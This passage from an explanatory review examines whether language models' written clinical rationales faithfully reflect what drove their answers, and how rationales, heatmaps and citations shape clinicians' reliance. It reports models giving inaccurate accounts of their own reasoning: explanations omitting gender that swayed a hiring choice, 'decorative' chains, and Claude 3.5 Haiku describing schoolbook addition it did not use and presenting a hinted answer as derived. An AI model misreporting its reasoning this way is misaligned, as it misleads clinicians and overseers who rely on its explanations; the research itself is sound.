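The researchers count the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as causal, for a score of 3 out of 5. But the case description doesn't mention the last two. If the software removed nothing, the question was unchanged and the answer changed by chance. If it removed the findings that suggest the syndrome, it tested those findings a second time. Without the two inferred concepts, the score would be 1 out of 3.

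An inferred diagnosis is a step in the reasoning, so testing it requires changing the reasoning. One could add a line saying that a genetic test has ruled out DiGeorge syndrome and see whether the answer changes. This targets the right step, although it also adds a new fact to the case. Afolabi and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring a quotation for every step, which restricts their test to evidence in the question.

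The researchers also had this question reworded three times with all the clinical details intact, and one rewording changed GPT-4o-mini's answer. Some of the answer changes seen after a detail was removed may therefore have come from the new wording.

### Measuring how much each finding matters

Matton addressed part of the redundancy problem by measuring how far the answer shifts, instead of only whether it flips. A second language model rewrites the question with one concept altered or removed, and the model under test answers each version many times. The effect of a concept is the average distance between the two sets of answers:

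Effect = average of D(answers to the altered question, answers to the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The method then calculates how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often they are cited, so it is high when a model most often cites the concepts that affect it most.

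This method would detect a fall in the share of "embolism" answers from 99% to 90%, which a test that looks for flipped answers would probably miss. It also covers concepts that the explanation does not cite. Bolla's score cannot detect the influence of those concepts, because it is calculated by removing only the concepts that the explanation cites.

In a hiring example, GPT-3.5 was given a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman as candidates for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. On medical questions, the method revealed misleading explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier.

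This is better evidence of unfaithfulness than a low removal score, because it identifies something that affected the answer but was missing from the explanation. It does not fully solve the redundancy problem. The Wells program would still return "likely" every time, so no single item would show an effect.

### Changing the case and damaging the chain

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest clinical experiment, which combined several of these tests. It analyzed about 364,000 responses from 14 models to questions from four medical exam collections. The models date from 2023 to 2025, the newest being Claude Haiku 4.5.

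In the main test, software altered a clinical detail in the question. It changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped "mild" with "severe" or "acute" with "chronic". It then recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its chain mentioned the new detail. The results cover the 11 models whose chains the researchers had stored:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
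|---|---|---|
| **Chain mentioned the new detail** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Chain did not mention it** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The researchers focus on the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. For most of the models, the rate was between 68% and 96%. In one example, the question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The software changed "acute" to "chronic", but Llama 3.1 went on writing about the acute form and named the same drug.

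Part of the behavior behind the 72.9% figure is what a good doctor would do. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, both judged that the edit had not clearly changed the correct answer. Keeping the answer was therefore defensible in nearly every case, so the evidence against the models is that they did not mention the new detail.

A chain can also reasonably leave out an edited detail. A doctor explaining why a patient has pneumonia might not mention the patient's age, even if the question had been edited to change it from 40 to 75. Llama's chain made a more serious mistake by describing a condition the question no longer asked about. The 72.9% does not separate chains that contradict the edited question from chains that reasonably omit the detail.

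Even Llama's chain might have been faithful. If the model overlooked the word "chronic", perhaps because it had memorised the original question, then a chain about acute mountain sickness accurately reflects the problem the model was solving. The chain would still be poorly grounded, because it misreads the question.

In 16.6% of the edits, the new detail changed the answer but the chain did not mention it, which is arguably more worrying. The answer changed after 19.5% of the edits overall, and in about 85% of those cases the chain did not mention the detail. This resembles a failed hint test, but with ordinary clinical facts instead of an artificial hint. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a chain may stop citing a fever that the patient no longer has.

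Some of the changed answers could also have hurt a patient. The two clinicians judged 75 of them. One called 17.3% harmful and the other 33.3%, with 13.3% called harmful by both. In one case, a change to the patient's age or sex led the model to treat signs resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent.

Searching for particular words was a crude way to detect mentions. When a language model instead judged whether the chain had used the new detail, the overall decoupling rate was almost the same, at 74.3%. The results differed more for individual models. For the medical reasoning model HuatuoGPT-o1, the rate was 79.5% with the word search and 70.9% with the language-model judge.

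Following Lanham, Xu and colleagues also kept the question unchanged and altered the reasoning chain. They cut it in half, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and then let the model continue. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. However, the models could still see the question, so they could have worked out a missing step again. Average accuracy can also stay steady when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

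If the answers had followed the damaged chains, that result would also have been ambiguous. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read images as well as text, warns that a model may defer to whatever reasoning it is given. In that case, an answer that follows an edited chain reflects the model's compliance with that chain, and the model's own reasoning may have worked differently.

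In the last test, nine open models answered the questions directly, without writing a chain of reasoning first. The typical model did about as well as it had with a chain, and Llama 3.1 did 12 points better without one. This is good evidence that these models did not need written reasoning for exam questions with a short list of options. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment on dementia records, by contrast, GPT-4's best result with rationales was about six points higher than its best without.

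The difference may come from the task. Barez and colleagues describe an argument that chains matter most when the model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps. The chain is then part of the computation. Choosing a drug for mountain sickness from four options takes little working out. Finding the Wells items in a long hospital record, adding them up and comparing the total with a cut-off takes more, and a model might well need to write down the subtotals. None of the three clinical studies tested that kind of task, so their results may not carry over to it.

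Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker charge than "unfaithful", which also requires the chain to misdescribe what drove the answer. A decorative chain could still help a reader check the answer.

### Looking inside the model

Readers can occasionally spot unfaithful reasoning in the text. Barez and colleagues give the example of a chain that calculates one side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so the written calculation cannot have produced the final answer. Five physicians looked for such silent corrections in the answers that Afolabi's three models gave to patients' questions, and flagged between 0.7% and 3.3% of them. A coherent rationale contains no such clue, so researchers have to examine the computation that produced it to test it directly.

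The clearest examples come from arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, contributed to its answer when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum from something like a memorised table, while another did exact addition. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another case, a trigonometry question included a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as a step towards 4.

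Zaman and Srivastava also looked inside their small models with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into the words they most resemble. In chains that never mentioned the Stanford professor, words related to the hint appeared internally at the start of reasoning steps and around turning points such as "however". This suggests that the hint was shaping the argument as the model wrote it, although the technique shows only that the information was present. They needed the mediation analysis to show that the chain then affected the answer.

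Redundancy also complicates evidence from a model's internals. Models often contain several routes to the same answer, and when researchers block one, another can take over. Barez and colleagues cite this "Hydra effect" as one reason why deleting a step from a reasoning chain often changes nothing. Much of the evidence for the effect comes from small models. Outside researchers also rarely have the access to commercial systems that these internal methods need, and the most detailed methods take a great deal of computation on large models.

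Nobody appears to have tested a clinical rationale this way. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that compared a model's internal representations with its written reasoning. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which looks for where models represent medical concepts, also describes such work as only beginning. To run the test on the case of the breathless patient, a researcher would find the model's internal representation of the swollen calf, suppress it, and check whether the model rated embolism as less likely and whether it still wrote sentence 4.

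## How rationales and citations change clinicians' decisions

A clinician sees a diagnosis, some reasons and perhaps a few citations, and has to decide whether to change her mind. She can't suppress part of the model or rerun it with a finding removed. Ideally she accepts the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance.

### Two rates of reliance

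Measuring appropriate reliance takes two answers from the clinician, one before she sees the advice and one after. Schemmer and colleagues turned these into two rates, which Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied to physicians:

- **Relative AI reliance.** Among cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right, this is the share in which she switched to the model's answer.
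- **Relative self-reliance.** Among cases where the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong, this is the share in which she kept her own answer.

Perfect reliance would give 100% on both measures. They exclude cases where the clinician and the model were both right or both wrong, because taking the advice could not have changed whether the answer was correct.

Accuracy alone can't replace the rates at which clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients. For 20 of them she is wrong and the model is right, and for 10 she is right and the model is wrong. If she always takes the model's advice, she corrects 20 mistakes and makes 10 new ones, a net gain of 10 correct diagnoses. If she takes it for half of the 20 and none of the 10, she also gains 10. Her accuracy is the same either way, but her rates of accepting correct advice and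 rejecting wrong advice are 100% and 0% in the first case, and 50% and 100% in the second.

How often clinicians agree with a model is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, notes that counting how often clinicians agree with the advice or switch their answers doesn't capture whether the advice was correct. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians across four medical studies and found up to 81% alignment with the AI but differing levels of appropriate reliance.

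Definitions of over-reliance also vary between studies. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and counts a switch to the AI's wrong answer as over-reliance even if the user's first answer was also wrong. Schemmer's rates would exclude that case. Over-reliance figures from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

### Heatmaps and biased advice

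Clinicians followed bad advice from software before any of it came from language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system is called automation bias.

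Showing clinicians the grounds for a model's suggestion may help them spot bad suggestions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For some patients, a model rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. For three of the patients, the researchers used a model they had trained to be biased. One such model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

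The clinicians were about 73% accurate without help. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account of the study, Malcom and Smith report that the ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not reverse that loss, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

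To catch that error, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones and work out that the model was using them as a sign of age. A sentence like "pneumonia is likely because she is over 80" would be much easier to reject, but a language model with the same bias might never write it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, when changing a detail such as the patient's age altered the answer, the reasoning chain usually did not mention the new detail.

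Heatmaps may add little to good AI advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### Written reasons for radiologists

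Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested reasons written in prose. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years in medicine. All of them diagnosed the same 20 patients, from a collection that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as a challenge to readers. Each case had a few lines of history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses without seeing any answer options. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

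- 24 radiologists had no support.
- 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with a brief reason at most.
- 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses, the most likely at the top, with a short justification for each.
- 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

Spitzer and colleagues call the step-by-step format a chain of thought. In the example they print, however, GPT-4 names the diagnosis in its first sentence and gives the reasons afterwards, so those reasons could not have influenced the diagnosis. The patient is a 59-year-old woman, blind in one eye for years, with a mass behind the eye and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The step-by-step output correctly diagnosed melanoma of the eye, while the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma.

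Even the successful output contained a poorly grounded reason. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it cited the surgical removal of the patient's eye. According to the case description, surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue, but the description includes no laboratory result. A radiologist who accepted the diagnosis would have been right, even though the record did not contain the confirmation that the heading implied.

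The table shows how often GPT-4 was right in each format and how much better the radiologists did than those without support.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 65% for the top entry, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

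Only the step-by-step format produced a clear gain. It also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Output length cannot explain this, because the lists were slightly longer, at about 209 words against 189 for the step-by-step format.

### How much of the gain came from better advice

Each of the three formats came from a different prompt, and GPT-4's diagnoses differed between them as well as the presentation. It correctly diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients when it wrote step-by-step reasons and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One patient in 20 is five percentage points, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points between the two groups.

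The model's lists ranked the correct diagnosis first for 13 patients and second for another three. Radiologists who saw the lists were therefore shown the correct diagnosis as often as those who saw step-by-step reasons, but for those three patients they had to choose it over the one the model ranked first.

As a check, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without support. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect.

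That check is weak evidence against written reasons. The percentages correspond to only eight cases, and scores that high suggest GPT-4 was right about nearly all of them. Such cases can show whether radiologists accept good advice, but not whether written reasons help them reject bad advice.

The researchers also ran a regression on all 20 cases that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the diagnosis alone. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in different formats, and some mistakes are harder to spot than others, so the adjustment may not have separated the effect of the format from differences between the patients. The trial is some evidence that step-by-step reasons help, but the format's true benefit is probably smaller than 12.2 points.

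### When the radiologists followed GPT-4

Spitzer and colleagues also measured adherence, the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, they compared the radiologist's diagnosis with the top entry.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
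| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 about 30% of the time, whether it gave step-by-step reasons or almost none. Compared with almost no reasons, step-by-step reasons seem to have made radiologists somewhat more likely to accept correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

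When the top entry was wrong, radiologists who saw lists followed it far more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. They cite older research in which people failed to notice what was missing from a branching diagram of possible faults. The explanation is plausible, and worrying because a differential diagnosis is meant to keep doctors considering alternatives.

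The cases may also explain part of the difference. Nobody recorded each radiologist's diagnosis before they saw the advice, so adherence includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided. The top entry in GPT-4's lists was wrong for seven patients, compared with five when it gave only a diagnosis and four when it used the step-by-step format. If the additional mistakes were ones that radiologists often make unaided, adherence to the lists would look high even if the lists had influenced no one. Without the initial diagnoses, neither of Schemmer's rates can be calculated from this trial.

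The correctness of the diagnosis affected radiologists' decisions much more than the correctness of the explanation. With step-by-step reasons, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was wrong. In the other formats, a faulty explanation lowered adherence by 9 to 13 percentage points, but a wrong diagnosis lowered it by around 60 points for radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. Experienced radiologists probably judged GPT-4's diagnosis against their own reading of the scan and did not examine the argument closely. If so, a better-grounded rationale might not have changed many of their decisions.

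The version of GPT-4 was from early 2024 and, on its own, was more accurate than any of the four groups. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so clinicians would see wrong advice less often and might be less prepared for it.

### CORA: citations and changes of mind

Chanda and colleagues did record a first answer. Their system, CORA, uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about skin disease. It searches European guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then searches up to two more times if it hasn't found enough evidence. In the study, the open model Llama-4 Scout then chose an answer from the options and cited the passages it had used.

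The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For every question, the physician:

1. answered without help
2. saw CORA's answer and its citations, and marked each citation as supporting that answer or not
3. kept or changed the original answer.

Software highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage, and the researchers hid the names of the sources so that a famous textbook would not sway anyone.

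The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

CORA was right in 171 of the cases where the physician was initially wrong, and the physician adopted its answer in 110 of them, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. CORA was wrong in 48 of the cases where the physician was initially right, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. The physicians were not simply copying CORA, which would have given rates of 100% and 0%. But they missed about a third of CORA's corrections and gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA disagreed.

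Those 17 abandoned answers make up most of the 23 harmful changes. In the other six, the physician changed a correct answer even though CORA had agreed with it.

Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | What the physician did | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
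| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 cases when no citation did.

### Did the citations cause the changes?

Convincing citations may well have made physicians switch to CORA's answer, as the table suggests, but the study cannot establish this because the physicians themselves decided which citations were supportive. A dermatologist who is unsure of her first answer may read a vague passage generously and also be ready to switch, while a colleague who is certain of his answer may dismiss the same passage and not switch. Their confidence would then produce the pattern in the table even if the citations had changed nobody's mind. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to rate the citations separately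 from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating. But the physicians had already seen CORA's answer by then, and people find it hard to keep the two judgements apart.

The samples for wrong advice are also small, at 23 and 25 cases. The 95% confidence interval for keeping the right answer is 17% to 53% when a citation seemed supportive and 79% to 100% when none did. A real difference is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

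Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that could settle the question. It would randomly pair right and wrong answers with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, or no citations. They also cite an experiment in which citations, even randomly selected ones, raised people's stated trust in a model's answers. That is better evidence of causation, but the participants were not experts and reported their trust without making medical decisions.

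The study had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, and none that reconsidered the question without CORA, so some of the 11.8-point gain may have come from a second look. The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only the 45.5% for which it classified the evidence it had found as sufficient. Citations could be less relevant in ordinary use, and busy clinicians might not read them, whereas these physicians had to rate every citation before moving on.

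A source can support a claim word for word and still not apply to the patient, like the D-dimer guideline in the breathless patient's case. A physician could read such a citation carefully, judge it supportive and make the wrong decision because of it. Chanda and colleagues' argument that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer is therefore too strong, at least for patients' cases.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

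Perceived citation support was a useful signal of whether CORA was right. Among cases where either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. So even when no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right twice as often as the physician in these cases.

The physicians' more frequent mistake was to ignore good advice. They turned down a correct answer 61 times and gave up a right one to follow CORA at most 17 times. The counts also show what other strategies would have achieved:

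- CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always copied it would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians did.
- With perfect reliance, they would have kept all 521 of their right first answers and made all 171 available corrections, for a score of 94.0%.

This result complicates the case for asking clinicians to check a model's reasons. When a model is more accurate than its readers, those who always copy it can be right more often than those who judge its answers carefully but imperfectly. But the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, and clinicians who copied CORA would also have lost all 48 correct answers that differed from CORA's. The 94.0% is a better target, and reaching it would require citations that look weak when the model's answer is wrong.

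### Trials with language models

Other experiments with language models suggest similar risks, although few isolate the effect of the rationale. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians read the reasoning trace of OpenAI's o3 and ranked its final output against others. When they preferred its trace, they ranked its output first 57.7% of the time. The study reports over-reliance, meaning trust in an incorrect output, at 23.9%, and distrust of a correct output at 4.6%. These physicians tended to trust the output too much, whereas those who used CORA more often ignored good advice. However, ranking an output highly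 does not show that a physician would treat a patient based on it.

Teaching clinicians about AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was designed to compare trained physicians who saw erroneous recommendations with others who saw error-free ones. Chanda and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe a study in which flawed suggestions lowered accuracy despite such training. Another approach is to change what appears beside the advice. In March 2026, Lahore University of Management Sciences was recruiting for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial planned for 50 physicians. Participants would learn the model's overall accuracy and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

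The timing of advice may matter as much as its content. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases. In one of them, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. The copilot made suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the physician was still asking questions, and the study reports a sign of over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier trial with general practitioners in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Asking doctors to commit to an answer first, as Chanda and colleagues did, protects their independent judgement but may make them less willing to use good advice.

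A non-medical experiment suggests that a written explanation can be less useful than a probability for catching an AI's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI's predictions. Those who also read a language model's explanation agreed with correct predictions 84.2% of the time but recovered from wrong ones only 16.2% of the time. Those who saw the predicted probability instead agreed 75.8% of the time and recovered 37.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. People solved only 24.6% of the puzzles without help, so many probably couldn't have recognised a wrong prediction however it was explained, whereas a clinician with years of training has more knowledge to check an explanation against.

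In real clinics, the influence of a language model can be hard to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot with those of physicians who had no such help. A classifier barely did better than chance at telling the notes apart, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. The result suggests little wholesale copying, but the trial cannot exclude the kind of error that Chanda and colleagues found, because a few physicians who gave up a right diagnosis after bad advice would hardly change the notes as a whole.

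### Showing the model's record on similar cases

Clinicians might rely on a model more appropriately if they knew how often it is right about patients like theirs. For the breathless patient, a program could report how often the model has been right about people with chest pain after recent surgery. This figure gives no medical reason for the diagnosis, so it is not a rationale.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) bases its advice for clinical decision support on a study of 272 participants. It reports that information about performance on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, while a statement of overall accuracy did not. The participants were not clinicians. The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited American adults online and asked them to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

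Each participant judged 40 people from details such as age, education and job. One group had no help, and the others saw predictions from a model that got 32 of the 40 right. To produce the model's record on similar cases, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to group people by how often the main model was right about them. Participants then saw a line such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

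The main model was wrong about eight people. For four of them, the researchers made sure that the confidence score and the record on similar people were suitably low. For the other four, both were misleadingly high. The table compares participants' odds of following these wrong predictions with those of participants who saw only the prediction.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following wrong advice, figures suitably low | Odds of following wrong advice, figures misleadingly high |
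|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.38 (not significant) | 1.31 (not significant) |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and record on similar people | 81.5% | 0.55 | 1.88 |

When the AI's prediction was wrong, showing its record on similar people helped if that record was low and did harm if it was high. When the AI was wrong but confident, participants who saw the record followed the wrong prediction more often than those who saw no such figure. They followed it somewhat less often than participants who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results are hard to reconcile with Gurney and colleagues' claim that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

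The average scores don't favour the record over a confidence score either. Compared with people without help, the group with the record scored significantly higher, by 3.5 points, as did the group with the confidence score, by 4.5 points. Neither figure made participants feel that they understood the AI better. Participants also received feedback after every answer, which doctors rarely get so quickly.

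In medicine, much would depend on which patients the program counts as similar. It might group the breathless patient with others who had recent surgery and a swollen calf, and the model could have an excellent record on them because most had a clot. If her blood pressure also differed between her arms, a possible sign of aortic dissection, that record would overstate the model's accuracy for her.

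## Whether better explanations lead clinicians to use these systems

Clinicians in these experiments saw a model's advice because researchers showed it to them. On an ordinary shift, a doctor has to open the program herself, and she may choose not to. Many researchers expect better explanations to make doctors more willing to use these systems. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) make the usual argument that medical AI systems outperform people, yet doctors rarely use them because it is often unclear how the systems reach their decisions.

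Researchers call the outcome they hope for "adoption", but they use the word for at least four things. For a doctor treating the breathless patient, these might be:

- **Trust.** She says that she has confidence in the program.
- **Intention.** She says that she would use it if her hospital had it.
- **Use.** She opens it and types in the patient's findings.
- **Following the advice.** The program puts embolism first, and she orders the scan because of that.

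For better explanations to increase adoption through trust, they must raise a clinician's trust in the system, that trust must lead her to intend to use it, and she must act on that intention in a crowded emergency department. Any of these steps can fail. She may trust a program that her hospital has not bought, or use one every day while doubting many of its suggestions.

### Preferences and intentions

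When asked, clinicians nearly always say they want explanations. Of the 33 physicians whom Wagner and Schlippe surveyed, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, including 64% who strongly agreed. They gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box around the suspicious part of the image. But 50% of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation.

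Smaller studies find similar preferences. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) showed 14 clinicians in Bangladesh three maternal health cases, and they preferred an explanation that combined readable rules with SHAP scores in 30 of 42 answers. The reported p-value of below 0.001 probably overstates the evidence, because each clinician answered three times. Fewer clinicians preferred the combined explanation in the high-risk case (8 of 14) than in each of the other two (11 of 14).

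In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten participants rated how likely they were to adopt a cancer-staging system with explanations compared with a black box, on a five-point scale where 3 was neutral. The median rating was between 4 and 5 for all three kinds of explanation. A high rating was easy to give, because participants did not have to spend time reading the explanations and nobody checked whether they would use such a system a month later.

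Questionnaires about language-model rationales have the same limit, because a clinician can report confidence in a system and still not use it. In *EviGen* (2026), clinical reviewers compared evidence-linked rationales with free-form ones by rating statements such as "I am confident in [System]. I feel that it works well."

There is also some evidence that clinicians can find a system easier to understand without trusting it more. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each judged one of three scenarios. Explainability ratings averaged 3.92 for a triage system and about 4.5 for the other two, but trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly. The study could detect only large differences, and the scenarios differed in more than explainability, so a modest effect on trust remains possible.

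Trust and intention to act can also differ. A survey of patients, *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, found that patients most trusted a doctor working alone. Yet they preferred decisions by a doctor who used a risk score, and said they would act on those more often than on decisions by a doctor who used AI. Measuring only trust in that survey would have led to the wrong prediction of what patients preferred, though clinicians may answer differently.

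### What clinicians want to know

In interviews about how they would use an explanation, clinicians give answers that suggest they are not waiting for a better account of how the model works.

Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures, but the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing routine. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review of health professionals' views, describes two studies whose participants wanted to understand the output and had no interest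 in the model. One resident physician told researchers, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works."

For the breathless patient, such a clinician would probably be most interested in sentence 3 of the rationale, because it leads to a scan. She would care less about whether the sentence faithfully reports what produced the diagnosis, at least until the advice turned out to be wrong.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, studied what physicians look for in a model's reasoning. Physicians and six language models questioned a simulated patient in each of nine cases, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Eleven other physicians read the results and talked through their impressions. They called the questioning a cornerstone of medicine, and checked whether each question followed from the last or looked like guesswork. A rationale like the four sentences about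 the breathless patient starts from a finished list of findings, so it contains no questioning for physicians to judge, however well it is worded.

Even so, the same physicians regarded a correct diagnosis as decisive. One said that if the diagnosis is wrong, even the clearest line of questioning won't help. Physicians' ratings of the analyses for diagnostic accuracy and for soundness of reasoning had a correlation of 0.76. Sound reasoning tends to produce correct diagnoses, but some physicians may also have rated the reasoning highly because they agreed with the diagnosis. If so, making a model more accurate would improve physicians' opinions of its explanations even if the explanations stayed the same.

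Another 37 physicians ranked the analyses. Their opinion of the models rose with the models' scores on medical benchmarks, but the gains shrank as scores increased, so a physician reading a case may not notice the difference a few more exam points make.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed clinicians about software that predicts which patients will get worse. They concluded that explanations are critical for initial trust but become less important as clinicians learn from experience whether the alerts are useful. The clinicians were not very worried when different methods explained the same accurate alert differently, even though two conflicting explanations cannot both be full and accurate accounts of what the software did.

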